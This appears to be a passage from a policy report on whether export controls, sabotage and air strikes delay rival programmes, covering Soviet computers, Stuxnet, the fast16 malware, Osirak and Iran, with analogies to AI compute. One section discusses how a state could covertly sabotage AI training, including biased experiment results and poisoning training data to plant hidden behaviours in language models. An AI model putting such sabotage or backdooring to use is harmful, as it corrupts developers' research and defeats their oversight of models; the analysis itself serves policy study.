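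Mass production is harder, and low output can itself slow improvement. Companies outside the communist countries shipped over 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet output was 100 to 1,000 times smaller. American manufacturers said their huge output helped them quickly find the production steps that spoiled the most chips. Soviet factories had fewer chances to learn this way. Customers also needed spare parts and help. Goodman cites an institute in Uzbekistan that ran its Ryad computer for three hours a day, compared with a norm of 15, because the machine overheated in a room without air conditioning.

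An AI chip programme resembles Ryad more than the bomb programme, because it needs a million or more chips a year and the chips it is trying to match keep improving.

Existing expertise shortened the delay in most cases where the country eventually built the technology. Scientists keep what they have learned after a foreign government stops sending documents. Britain and China still had trained people when their partners cut them off, and China also kept equipment. Argentina had its own engineers but relied on European companies for much of the Condor missile, which made the project easier to disrupt.

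Other suppliers mattered most for India. The United States controlled Crays, but India needed only a British chip that distributors sold around the world. The Soviet Union, by contrast, faced an embargo by nearly all the countries that made advanced computers. Commey's model of several routes to a substitute would predict this difference, since closing one route adds little delay while others stay open.

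These conditions tended to occur together, and six cases are too few to separate their effects. The bomb projects had a fixed technical goal, needed only small numbers of weapons and had received earlier help, so any of the three could explain why they went quickly. The cases still give good reason to doubt claims that a country will catch up in AI chips because China built a bomb in the 1960s.

### Why the record favours success

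Successful substitutes for denied technology are much easier to find in the historical record than failed ones. A nuclear test makes news around the world, and a new supercomputer appears at the top of a public ranking. A stalled programme may lose its budget without any announcement, and a government that never starts one because it cannot get the parts may leave no record.

The table probably overrepresents programmes that succeeded despite denial, because five of its six produced something that worked. Suppose that states deny technology to 20 programmes and five find a substitute. If historians write about all five successes but only three of the 15 failures, readers will see a success rate of 63% when the true rate is 25%, and may conclude that denial usually fails.

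Some of the successful cases include failures. Before Ryad, another Soviet ministry tried to build computers that ran IBM programs, but Goodman writes that the attempt failed because of inexperience and inadequate circuits. That attempt is little known, as is the Yerevan memory factory. Much of the evidence about such failures was secret at the time, and the CIA did not release its 1985 assessment of the Soviet lag until 2010.

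People with opposing interests can also benefit from telling the same success story. A government that has built a substitute wants to celebrate its independence, and foreign companies that have lost sales want to show that the restriction was pointless. Retelling can also simplify the story. *Giga hit or mega flop?* (Down To Earth, 1998) recounts the United States' refusal to sell India a Cray Y-MP ten years earlier but omits the X-MP that Washington had approved.

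The officials who run export controls have the opposite incentive, to claim every stalled programme as a success. Such claims can be doubtful. The Condor missile project, for example, might have ended anyway through lack of money or a change of policy. To correct the record, historians would therefore need to list more failed programmes and also establish what each one lacked when it stopped, and whether a foreign supplier could have provided it.

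## Sabotage cases: heavy water, centrifuges and corrupted calculations

Sabotage is harder to study than export controls, which governments publish on known dates. The attacker hides the sabotage, and the victim may not notice it or may prefer not to admit it. The best records come from two campaigns against nuclear programmes, in wartime Norway and in Iran.

### The Norwegian heavy-water plant

During the Second World War, German physicists wanted heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, to sustain a chain reaction in a reactor. Such a reactor could have made plutonium for a bomb. The only plant that produced heavy water in quantity was at Vemork in Norway, which Germany had occupied since 1940.

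A mistaken measurement had contributed to this dependence. In 1941 the physicist Walther Bothe concluded that graphite absorbed too many neutrons to work in a reactor, probably because his sample was impure. American reactors later used graphite successfully. Bothe's error may have set the German programme back more than any raid did, but historians disagree about how much it mattered, since the German army also thought pure graphite too expensive.

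An Allied attempt to reach the Vemork heavy-water plant in Norway failed in November 1942, and 41 people died. In February 1943 Norwegian commandos destroyed the plant's heavy-water equipment and about 500 kilograms of heavy water. The Germans restarted production in April and fully restored it by summer. If the plant had been making about 100 kilograms a month, they lost about five months of output, plus two months to repairs.

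The Allies attacked the site again in November 1943, when more than 100 American bombers killed about 20 Norwegian civilians but barely damaged the heavy-water equipment in the basement. The raid still led the Germans to stop production there and ship the remaining stock to Germany. In February 1944 Norwegian saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it, killing 18 people.

Germany's last reactor experiment, in early 1945, used about 1.5 tonnes of heavy water and failed to sustain a chain reaction. Kurt Diebner, one of the programme's leaders, later blamed the loss of the Norwegian supply, which reflected better on him than scientific failure would have. But the German army had decided in 1942 that a bomb would come too late for the war. The attacks therefore probably delayed a reactor, but Germany was not close to building the bomb the Allies feared.

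### Centrifuge counts at Natanz

Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010, is the best-measured case of sabotage because international inspectors regularly visited its apparent target, Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant's centrifuges spin at high speed to concentrate the type of uranium needed for reactor fuel or, at higher purity, for bombs. Stuxnet changed the centrifuges' speed and hid the changes from their operators. Researchers widely attribute it to the United States and Israel.

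Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) counted centrifuges in groups of 164 called cascades. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) used these counts to estimate that Iran removed and replaced about 1,000 machines in late 2009 or early 2010, out of a peak of 8,692. Most of the problems were in one of the plant's three sections, which had 18 cascades.

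| Date | Enriching uranium | Ready but not enriching | Out of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 August 2009 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 November 2009 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| 31 January 2010 | 6 | 1 | 11 |
| 24 May 2010 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 August 2010 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The 11 cascades out of use in January held 1,804 centrifuges, but Iran may have disconnected many that still worked. Warrick (2011), in *Iran's Natanz nuclear facility recovered quickly from Stuxnet cyberattack*, reported that over about six months the inspectors' cameras at the plant recorded workers carrying out crate after crate of broken equipment. Hundreds of replacements then arrived, according to Daily Alert, a news digest.

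Iran's centrifuges often broke without sabotage. Officials close to the IAEA told Albright and colleagues that failures could reach 10% a year, which for 8,692 machines would mean about 430 in six months, leaving a little over half of the 1,000 losses unexplained. Faulty parts might explain the rest, but Albright and colleagues thought it odd that the plant's second section would be worse built than its first, and that its machines would take so long to fail. They also could not confirm that the plant had the equipment Stuxnet looked for, but President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted that hostile software had caused problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges".

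Iran's output of low-enriched uranium rose over the same months. Jones (2011), in *What Cyber Attack?*, calculated from the inspectors' reports that it was about 90 kilograms a month by early 2011, 60% more than in 2009.

The table suggests that the plant could lose so many machines and still produce more because most of them were idle at the time. Six cascades were enriching uranium both before and after the losses, and nearly all those that went out of use seem to have come from the group that was ready but idle. However, at least six of the 12 idle cascades had been enriching uranium in June 2009, and Albright and colleagues thought a problem had probably stopped them. Natanz had 53 cascades installed in February 2011, the same number as at its November 2009 peak, so it had not grown in 15 months.

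After February 2010, Iran also fed more uranium into its centrifuges for each kilogram of product, which Albright and colleagues thought could mean that the machines were enriching inefficiently. In mid-November 2010, Iran briefly stopped all enrichment without giving a reason. Albright, Stricker and Walrond (2010), in *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report*, asked whether Stuxnet was responsible. Iran may have stopped to repair damage or clean its computers.

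### How long Stuxnet delayed Iran

Published estimates of the delay Stuxnet caused range from none to five years or more. The Russian security company Kaspersky suggested that Stuxnet may have set back Iran's progress towards a nuclear weapon by five years or more, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran’s nuclear program?*. Rebecca Slayton of Cornell University put the setback at under three months in the Belfer Center's *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017).

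Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, argued that the attack may have helped Iran. She found the evidence of damage circumstantial and saw no setback in the plant's performance, although she accepted that it might have grown faster without the attack. Iran then protected its nuclear sites more carefully, which made later cyberattacks harder. Foreign governments believed that the programme had suffered badly, which she thought let Iran advance quietly.

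Her case that Iran avoided a large setback is much stronger than her case that it benefited overall. Iran gained from better security, but she had no way to weigh that against the lost expansion. The claim about complacency is also doubtful, because the IAEA reported Iran's progress every few months and analysts such as Jones publicised it.

Much of the disagreement is about which milestone to measure. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, Albright, Brannan and Walrond concluded in February 2011 that Stuxnet had delayed the plant's expansion and used up scarce spare centrifuges, but had not delayed the build-up of enriched uranium. The counts support both statements. According to the Cato Institute, Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013, which is hard to reconcile with a five-year delay in getting a weapon.

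The attackers may have wanted to forestall an Israeli air strike as well as delay Iran's programme. Aanonsen (2025), in *The technopolitics of cybersecurity*, recounts reports that President George W. Bush asked for an alternative to relying on diplomacy or supporting an Israeli air strike. If Stuxnet persuaded Israel to wait, centrifuge counts don't capture that delay. It did not remove the motive for a strike, since Israel and the United States both openly bombed Natanz in 2025.

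### The limits of cyber sabotage

Jon Lindsay argued in the journal *Security Studies* in 2013 that an operation as complex as Stuxnet mainly suits a powerful state acting against a weaker one. Some commentators took Stuxnet as proof of nearly the opposite, that software now let weak states attack strong ones cheaply. Lindsay also argued that states find cyberattacks most attractive when deterrence is working, because they want to do some harm without starting a war.

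Slayton explains that to damage a machine in a predictable way, the attackers had to understand the physical process as well as the computers that controlled it. Much of that knowledge exists only in engineers' heads, and obtaining it takes human spies. She estimated that Stuxnet probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran. The expense does not make the attack irrational, since both sides valued Iran's nuclear programme far above what either spent.

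Aanonsen also reviews an argument by the political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer that a covert cyber operation cannot be fast, powerful and well controlled all at once, because improving one quality tends to weaken the others. Jason Healey, a former White House cyber official, replies that the effects of repeated operations can add up, and that states facing higher stakes may accept more risk than they have so far.

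Secrecy also limits what sabotage can achieve politically. Managers at Natanz reportedly blamed human error for the broken centrifuges, because their screens showed normal readings. Covert sabotage can delay a programme, but a government that mistakes it for an accident has no reason to reconsider its policy. This is a problem for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, whose lower levels of escalation rely on covert attacks to discourage a rival.

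Aanonsen cites research claiming that Iran's security services made cyber defence and attack important priorities after Iran understood what Stuxnet had done. In August 2012 an attack that American officials attributed to Iran wiped data from about 30,000 computers at the Saudi oil company Aramco. Iran might have built such tools anyway, but Stuxnet gave it a grievance and showed what they could do.

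### fast16 and the corruption of calculations

In April 2026 the security company SentinelOne described fast16, malicious software that appears to date from 2005, well before Stuxnet's attack on the centrifuges. It altered the results of engineering software that simulates physical processes, as SecurityWeek's *Pre-Stuxnet Sabotage Malware ‘Fast16’ Linked to US-Iran Cyber Tensions* reports, but did not break machines. It also spread across the victim's network, so a scientist who repeated a calculation on a colleague's computer would get the same wrong answer.

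SentinelOne named three programs that fast16 might have targeted. In May, Symantec's *Fast16* (2026) confirmed one of them, LS-DYNA, and added another, AUTODYN. Engineers use both for ordinary work such as simulating car crashes, but Symantec found that fast16 tampered only with simulations of high explosives compressing a material as dense as the uranium in an exploding nuclear weapon.

| Question | Established | Inferred or unknown |
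|---|---|---|
| Date | Files carry dates from July and August 2005 | Whether the attackers used it that year |
| Author | Its name appears in a leaked file linked to the US National Security Agency (NSA) | That the United States made it |
| Target | Simulations that match the design of a nuclear weapon | That the people running them were Iranian |
| Effect | Infected software gives wrong results | Whether anyone relied on the results, and how much time they lost |

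The date is fairly reliable. Anyone can forge the date on a file, but fast16 also checks for the products of a security company that stopped being an independent firm in August 2005, according to The Hacker News.

The evidence about who wrote fast16 is weaker. The leaked file was a list that helped the NSA's hackers recognise software they came across during operations. Such a list could include other countries' tools, so it is better evidence that the NSA knew of fast16 than that the agency wrote it. However, few governments had the necessary skills in 2005. In *Fast16 Malware*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) says that a state almost certainly wrote it, probably the United States. Symantec names neither an author nor a target country.

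Schneier also writes that the attackers used fast16 against Iran, but the published evidence for this is circumstantial. The Institute for Science and International Security, where Albright works, examined 157 academic publications in 2024 and concluded that Iran had probably used software like LS-DYNA in work related to nuclear weapons. An independent analyst writing on the website Reversemode (2026) considers an Iranian target plausible. The dates fit too, because the IAEA concluded in 2015 that Iran had modelled a nuclear explosive on computers between 2005 and 2009. But other countries were also interested in uranium bombs, including Pakistan, which had already built some.

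Nobody outside the affected laboratory knows what fast16 achieved. False results could have led designers to waste months changing a good design, or to miss the flaws in a bad one until they built it. Symantec thinks the software probably delayed a weapon, but acknowledges that experts might have noticed that the altered values were inconsistent with the rest of a simulation.

There are hints that someone noticed a problem. Symantec found that fast16 contained separate sets of changes for up to ten versions of the simulation software, and one set for an older version seems to have been added after a set for a newer one. The users may have gone back to the older version because the newer one was giving strange results, and the attackers may then have added changes for it. This is a guess based on the order of entries in a program, but if it is right, the users distrusted their software without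 suspecting an enemy.

### From simulations to AI training

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a state sabotaging AI training. The nearest confirmed incident involved an intern at the Chinese company ByteDance, which said in October 2024 that it had dismissed him for maliciously interfering with a model's training. ByteDance later sued him for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million). It denied reports that he had disrupted thousands of chips and caused more than $10 million of damage.

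The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that none has happened. About 20 years passed before anyone publicly explained fast16, and for almost ten of them a copy sat in a database that security researchers use.

Sabotage of AI training could be mistaken for ordinary faults, much as Stuxnet's damage at Natanz could pass for normal breakage. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days and traced six to silent data corruption, in which a chip returns a wrong result without reporting a fault. Google expected such errors to affect the training of its Gemini models every week or two. Because these faults are common, developers already have tools to catch them, and some of those tools would also detect careless sabotage.

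Training tolerates small random errors better than a physics simulation does. DeepSeek, for example, trained successfully with imprecise 8-bit arithmetic. An attacker would therefore need errors that consistently push the model in a harmful direction. Developers would probably notice large errors, because they use smaller runs to predict how a big one should progress. A slight loss of quality would be harder to notice, since nobody knows exactly how good a new model ought to be.

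Sabotaging experiments may do more damage than sabotaging the final training run. If false results make the worse of two training methods look better, a developer may use that method in every later model, and going back to a saved checkpoint would not correct the decision. The developer would appear to have made a poor research choice, as Bothe did with graphite.

Finding one such error could harm the developer more than the error itself, because the developer would no longer know which earlier results to trust. The journalist David Sanger reported in 2012 that the managers at Natanz came to distrust their instruments so much that they posted people inside the plant to describe what they saw. An AI developer might repeat its experiments on separate machines. Repeating all of them would leave only half its research compute for new work. With compute growing 2.5-fold a year, that would put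 its research about nine months behind for as long as the checks continued. Repeating one experiment in ten would put it only about 1.2 months behind.

Even without sabotage, a developer that has read about fast16 may start to doubt correct results, and an attacker could encourage this with a false rumour. Spreading one would take little effort, but unlike the damage to a broken centrifuge, the doubt would probably be short-lived, because checking the results would show that they were correct.

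### How vulnerable AI developers are

Published assessments suggest that a capable state could get into most AI projects. A 2024 RAND study, *Securing AI Model Weights*, concluded that developers could not yet reliably protect their models from the most capable states. The study dealt with theft. Tampering also requires the ability to change data, but an intruder who can read data is often close to being able to change it. In 2025 the American consultancy Gladstone AI warned that cheap attacks could put a data centre costing billions out of action for months, partly because important replacement parts come from China and take a long time to arrive. Gladstone withheld details that might help an attacker, so readers cannot check its estimates.

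A saboteur could also corrupt a rival's training data. In 2025 Anthropic, UK AISI and the Alan Turing Institute found that the number of corrupted documents needed to plant a hidden behaviour in a language model hardly rose with the model's size. The behaviour they tested was harmless, and their largest model was much smaller than the leading ones. They showed that a model can learn something its developer did not intend, but this is still far from a reliable way to delay a national programme.

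Sabotaging AI training also requires inside knowledge, but an attacker who has broken in can read much of it directly, because training happens entirely on computers. But the commercial programs that fast16 targeted changed only every year or so, and its makers still seem to have needed up to ten sets of changes to keep up. AI developers write much of their own training software and revise it constantly, so sabotage designed for one system might be out of date before it did any harm.

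An attacker could target tools that many developers share, which change more slowly, but would risk harming its own side. American and Chinese developers use many of the same open-source programs and, where they can get them, the same Nvidia chips. Stuxnet spread far beyond its target, which helped researchers find it, and Albright and colleagues worried that hostile states might reuse its code. Fast16 was designed to stay within the victim's network, and it remained hidden far longer.

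Later attacks would probably do less damage once sabotage has been discovered. Iran became more careful after Stuxnet, and an AI developer that found tampering could keep clean copies of its models and data offline, limit who can change its training software, and compare results across separate systems. These measures cost money and slow research, which benefits the rival, but they also take away much of the rival's ability to interfere again, perhaps just before the training run it most wants to stop.

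## Air strikes on nuclear programmes: cases and cross-national data

Victims may mistake sabotage for a breakdown, but a government whose reactor is bombed knows it was attacked and can change its plans at once. Historians have traced several nuclear programmes over the decades after they were bombed. The most disputed case is the reactor near Baghdad that Israel destroyed on 7 June 1981.

### What Israel destroyed at Osirak

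A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which forms when uranium absorbs neutrons inside a reactor. Iraq wanted to buy a type of French reactor that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight bombs a year. France instead agreed in 1975 to supply a research reactor, later known as Osirak, that was much less suited to making plutonium (Reiter, 2005, *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*).

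Eight Israeli F-16s wrecked Iraq's Osirak reactor in under two minutes, before it had started running. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and one French civilian, according to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. Iraq still had about 12 kilograms of highly enriched uranium that France had delivered as fuel in 1980, roughly half of what a simple bomb needs.

Estimates of how much plutonium Osirak could have made differ by a factor of 25. The highest comes from Jeremy Tamsett. Reiter considers Tamsett's defence of the raid the best argued. The last column shows how long Iraq would have needed to make eight kilograms of plutonium, the amount the IAEA treats as enough for one bomb.

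| Estimate by | Plutonium a year | Time to make 8 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Tamsett | 25 kg | 4 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 1 year |
| France | 4 kg | 2 years |
| Iraq, in 1979 | 2 kg | 4 years |
| CIA, in 1983 | 1 kg | 8 years |

The CIA thought that Iraq could raise the output to 10 kilograms by surrounding the reactor core with uranium, but that inspectors or French staff would probably notice. Iraq's own estimate deserves some weight because its scientists had no reason to understate the output they hoped for.

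Reiter argues that Iraq could not have collected the plutonium secretly. Collecting enough for one bomb would have required about 1,200 movements of highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool. French technicians worked at the site and reported daily, and IAEA inspectors would have visited every two to four weeks. Making plutonium would also have used extra fuel, which only France supplied. Critics answer that after an Iranian air raid in 1980, Iraq kept inspectors out for a few months by claiming that the site was unsafe. Some French technicians stayed even then. However, Iraq's commitment to admit French inspectors ran only until 1989, so Reiter's argument is stronger for the 1980s than for later years.

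### Iraq's secret programme

Iraq responded to the raid on Osirak by starting a secret weapons programme based on enriched uranium. In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) concluded from new Iraqi sources that no such programme had existed before, and found that the raid forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. Her policy brief for International Security, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, adds that Iraq meant Osirak to teach its scientists skills they would need if they later acquired a better reactor without inspectors. She described Iraq's earlier pursuit of a bomb as "both directionless and disorganized" (quoted by USC Dornsife). By September 1981 the secret programme had its own staff, ample funds and a clear order from Saddam Hussein, she wrote in an article quoted by Media Matters.

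Reiter gives a similar account of what followed. Saddam released the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar, whom he had imprisoned in 1979, and eventually put him in charge of the nuclear programme. Jafar persuaded him to remain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to accept inspections. Inspectors could then confirm that Osirak was in ruins while weapons work continued elsewhere. Soviet intelligence officers taught the Iraqis to disguise and disperse their plants, and to build walls that would blow away in an explosion but leave the frame standing for quick repair.

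The figures usually given for the programme's growth are less reliable than the growth itself. Reiter reports an increase from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. He cites Jafar's memoir and a CNN interview with another Iraqi scientist, Khidhir Hamza, from February 2003, weeks before the American invasion of Iraq. Reiter himself notes that Saddam's defector son-in-law called Hamza a "professional liar" and that David Albright, who had written an article with Hamza, came to think he exaggerated. Other figures differ widely:

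- Hamza also gave a figure of 12,000 scientists and technicians within six years, according to History News Network's *Israel's Attack on Osiraq*.
- The journalist Bob Woodward put the number at 5,000 people, as +972 Magazine's *Don't believe Bibi* reports.
- The Modern War Institute refers to a tenfold increase in scientists and money.

Some of these counts may include technicians while others don't, and the $10 billion could be a total for the decade, which would not be comparable with an annual budget. There is still good evidence of a large expansion, because Iraqi scientists who disagree about much else agree that it happened.

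By August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge and plans for 1,000. Jafar expected Iraq to have enough enriched uranium for one bomb by 1993 or 1994, and Albright estimated it would have enough for two by 1995. American bombing in the 1991 Gulf War missed some facilities because the United States didn't know about them. Inspectors who arrived after the war uncovered and dismantled the programme.

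Defenders of the raid say it kept Iraq from having a bomb in 1991. Former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak claimed a delay of up to 15 years. Kenneth Pollack, who had served on the US National Security Council, argued that even a modest delay was enough, because Iraq lost the Gulf War and was then subject to sanctions and inspections. Tamsett argues that losing Osirak pushed Iraq into uranium enrichment, whose technical problems it failed to solve in time.

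Braut-Hegghammer agrees with Tamsett that enrichment was harder, so they disagree mainly about what Iraq would have done with an intact reactor. Iraq began designing a secret plutonium reactor in 1985 but got no further than theoretical studies. That suggests the plutonium route was also too difficult for Iraq, although engineers who had run Osirak for a few years might have managed more. Reiter adds that by 1991 Iraq had not solved several bomb design problems that would have delayed a plutonium bomb just as much. Pollack's argument also relies on luck, since Israel could not have known in 1981 that Iraq would invade Kuwait nine years later.

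The raid probably did little to delay an Iraqi bomb and may have brought it closer. There is better evidence that it strengthened Saddam's resolve, because within months he committed people and money to building one.

### Syria's reactor

In September 2007 Israel bombed another unfinished reactor, which North Korea was helping Syria build at al-Kibar. Syria bulldozed the ruins, apparently to keep the IAEA from learning more, and never rebuilt it.

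Syria depended on North Korea much more than Iraq depended on any one supplier. Both countries lost their foreign reactor builder, in Iraq's case because France declined to rebuild Osirak. But Iraq had oil money, hundreds of trained scientists and a second route to a bomb, using centrifuge technology it bought from West Germany. Syria had no comparable alternative. It had also kept its reactor secret, so it could not ask for help with repairs without admitting that it had broken its promises to the IAEA.

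Prime Minister Menachem Begin publicly defended the Osirak raid, but Israel did not officially admit the strike on Syria until 2018. That silence made it easier for President Bashar al-Assad not to respond. Syria fell into civil war in 2011, so it had less than four years after the strike to restart its nuclear programme under normal conditions.

Braut-Hegghammer proposes in a policy brief that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the programme is. A state with very little may give up because starting again costs too much. A state that can already make its own nuclear fuel has the skills to rebuild quickly and powerful officials who want to. Attacks on programmes between these two stages should have mixed results. Syria fits the low end, but Iraq fits less well. In 1981 it could not make nuclear fuel and had no serious weapons programme, yet it responded with much greater effort.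 Money, trained people and Saddam's fear of Israel seem to have mattered at least as much as how advanced its facilities were.

### What the cross-national data add

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2009), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps collected every known case since 1941 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. They used the cases up to 2000 to test statistically what leads to an attack. Including attacks that leaders considered but rejected was important because it let them compare these with the attacks that were carried out.

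The best predictor of a strike on a nuclear programme is how threatened the attacker feels. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) explain in their later summary, *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, that an attack usually requires a history of violent conflict between the two states. Authoritarian countries are also more likely targets than democracies, and all the bombed programmes belonged to non-democratic governments.

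They found no sign that fear of retaliation or international condemnation generally deters attackers, though Fuhrmann's own history includes cases where such concerns contributed to restraint. The United States considered bombing Chinese nuclear plants in the early 1960s and North Korean ones in 1994, but held back partly because of the likely military costs. India planned a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s but dropped it partly for fear of condemnation.

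In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran was less likely than press coverage implied, because Iran had never fought a direct war with Israel or the United States. Israel and Iran exchanged missile and air strikes in April and October 2024, and Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. This sequence fits well with their theory that earlier conflict makes such attacks more likely, though it is only one case.

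*Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) is the main study of the results of bombing and covers 16 attacks from 1942 to 2007. It compares each programme's later progress with what the programme would probably have achieved without the attack, and counts indirect effects such as foreign suppliers withdrawing. Peacetime strikes caused a modest delay. Wartime strikes caused less delay, because many missed or the attackers did not know where the important facilities were.

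The 16 attacks provide less evidence than 16 separate cases would, because they targeted only four programmes: the German, Iraqi, Iranian and Syrian ones. Most of the wartime attacks hit the same few targets repeatedly, such as the Norwegian heavy-water plant and Iran's unfinished power station at Bushehr, which Iraq bombed several times in the 1980s. The only two peacetime attacks were Israel's raids on Iraq's Osirak reactor and on Syria, so the finding of a modest delay depends heavily on how one judges the Osirak raid.

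The two peacetime targets were also unusually easy, because each country had only one essential site and neither was close to a bomb. Kreps and Fuhrmann point out that strikes have worked best well before any threat was imminent, when they are also hardest to justify under international law.

### Iran since June 2025

Iran's programme lacked most of the weaknesses that helped Israel in Iraq and Syria. Fuhrmann and Kreps warned in 2012 that Iran had spread its facilities over several sites, might have other secret ones, and had the experts to rebuild without foreign help.

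Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, hitting enrichment facilities and centrifuge workshops and killing at least a dozen nuclear scientists. On 22 June American bombers struck the underground plants at Fordow and Natanz, and a submarine fired cruise missiles at Isfahan. Within two weeks officials had published or leaked very different estimates of the damage.

| Source | Date in 2025 | Estimate |
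|---|---|---|
| President Trump | 21 June, US time | Enrichment sites "obliterated" |
| US Defense Intelligence Agency, leaked first assessment | 24 June | Delay of a few months |
| Israel Atomic Energy Commission | 25 June | Delay of many years |
| Director of the CIA | 25 June | Key facilities would take years to rebuild |
| Rafael Grossi, head of the IAEA | Late June | Some enrichment possible within months |
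| Pentagon spokesman | 2 July | Delay of one to two years |

Some of these estimates are compatible. Iran could need years to rebuild a plant with thousands of centrifuges and still get a few hundred running within months. Those few hundred might be enough for a bomb, because Iran already had a large stock of uranium enriched to 60%. By the usual formula for enrichment work, this stock had received about 99% of the work needed to reach the 90% typical of weapons. The attackers had a strong interest in claiming success, and the leaked assessment was early and low-confidence.

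The IAEA's last estimate of Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% was 440.9 kilograms, and it dates from 13 June 2025. In September 2026 the agency reported that it could not establish the stock's size, composition or location, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). The agency counts about 42 kilograms as enough for one bomb if enriched further, so the estimated stock would be enough for ten. The bombing may have buried or destroyed some of the uranium, and Iran may have moved some.

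Iran may also have an enrichment plant that the attackers didn't destroy. On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, the day the bombing began. Weiss (2026) reports in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile* that the agency still doesn't know where the plant is. Diplomats suspect it is in a tunnel complex where Iran stores uranium enriched to 60%, and satellite images have shown vehicles moving nearby.

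Nuclear facilities came under attack again in the war that began on 28 February 2026 (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). Inspectors had returned to some undamaged sites in late 2025, though never to the bombed enrichment plants, and even that access nearly ended after the new war began. In June 2026, Grossi expected visits under an interim deal between Iran and the United States (Pandey, *IAEA Chief Says Inspections Of Iran Nuclear Sites Will Resume*, 2026). In September, he said there had been virtually no inspections for six months (Israel National News, *IAEA: Almost no nuclear inspections in Iran for six months*, 2026).

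By November, the Bushehr power station was the only site where inspectors still worked. Grossi said Iran now wanted a wider political agreement before it would let them return, according to the Arabic newspaper article *Grossi: We do not know where Iran's nuclear materials are* in Asharq Al-Awsat. The article also quotes Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, who ruled out access until the war ends permanently and Iran's conditions are met. He suggested the requests to visit bombed sites were probably meant to find out how well American weapons had worked.

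Iran maintains that its programme is peaceful. In March 2025 American intelligence agencies assessed that Iran was not building a bomb and that its leader had not restarted the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. Since the strikes, some Iranians have called for the country to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Outlook India's *The Nuclear Blind Spot Growing Inside Iran* (2026) reports that the government says it is still keeping to the treaty. Leaving would strongly suggest that Iran had decided to build a bomb, but staying is only weak evidence of restraint, because Iraq stayed in after 1981 to hide what it was doing.

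Iran's refusal to admit inspectors could have the same purpose. Iran could also be refusing in order to bargain for sanctions relief, or to avoid giving its enemies a list of surviving targets. Any of these three motives would lead it to refuse, so the refusal is weak evidence about Iran's resolve to build a bomb.

The strikes ended the inspectors' monthly and quarterly counts, which had made it possible to judge the damage from Stuxnet and were the best means of measuring the effect of the strikes themselves. Iran has surely lost much of its known capacity to enrich uranium, but how long the strikes have delayed its ability to build a bomb depends on a stock of material and a plant that nobody outside Iran can locate.

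### How far the comparison with AI compute holds

An attacker has different priorities when targeting AI chips than when targeting Iran's enriched uranium, because the chips soon go out of date, while the uranium took years to accumulate and does not.

Suppose a country needs 25 kilograms of enriched uranium for a bomb, makes five a year and has 20. A strike that stops production for two years delays the bomb by two years. If the strike also destroys half the stock, replacing it takes another two years. An AI programme whose compute triples every year would also lose two years if its growth stopped for that long, but destroying half its chips would add less than eight months. The stockpile is therefore as important a target as the plant when a bomb programme is close to completion, while for an AI programme the supply of new chips matters far more than the chips already installed.

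Foreign suppliers are therefore important in both fields. France's refusal to rebuild Osirak was one of the raid's clearer effects. A country that lost its data centres while under strict export controls would be in a position like Syria's.

Nuclear weapons also have a threshold that AI mostly lacks. A country with nine-tenths of the uranium it needs for a bomb can't build one, so a delay can matter enormously if a war or a change of government comes in the meantime, as Pollack argued about Iraq. An AI programme that loses half its compute still has its existing models, and its next one will be somewhat weaker or later. A strike on data centres therefore can't deny a rival AI as a successful strike on a nuclear programme might deny it a bomb. The two cases are more alike if some level of AI would bring a sudden and decisive advantage, as *Superintelligence Strategy* assumes. Even then, an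 attacker would have to guess where that level is, whereas physicists know how much uranium a bomb requires.

A large AI site is much harder to hide than a stock of uranium. Iran's 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% would fit in a few vehicles, and a plant big enough to enrich that material further for a bomb could fit in an ordinary industrial building. A data centre with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips needs roughly 140 megawatts, as much as a small city.

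A government could still hide AI compute by dividing it among many sites. With 100 sites, the same chips would need only about 1.4 megawatts at each, and every site would look like an ordinary company's data centre. The chips could serve customers or run small experiments, but large training runs would be slower. A first strike would give a rival a reason to disperse its programme despite this drawback, as the strike on Osirak did for Iraq, and the next strike would be harder. The most valuable products of an AI programme are also easier to hide than uranium. Copies of a trained model fit on a few storage drives, and engineers can take what they know anywhere.

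A strike on an AI programme might provoke a smaller backlash than the one seen in Iraq. Saddam could expand his nuclear programme more than tenfold because it had been small and unfocused. The United States and China already spend huge sums on AI, and no government could increase that spending tenfold. A strike could still persuade a government to take over private companies' chips or to move faster with fewer safety checks, neither of which needs much money.

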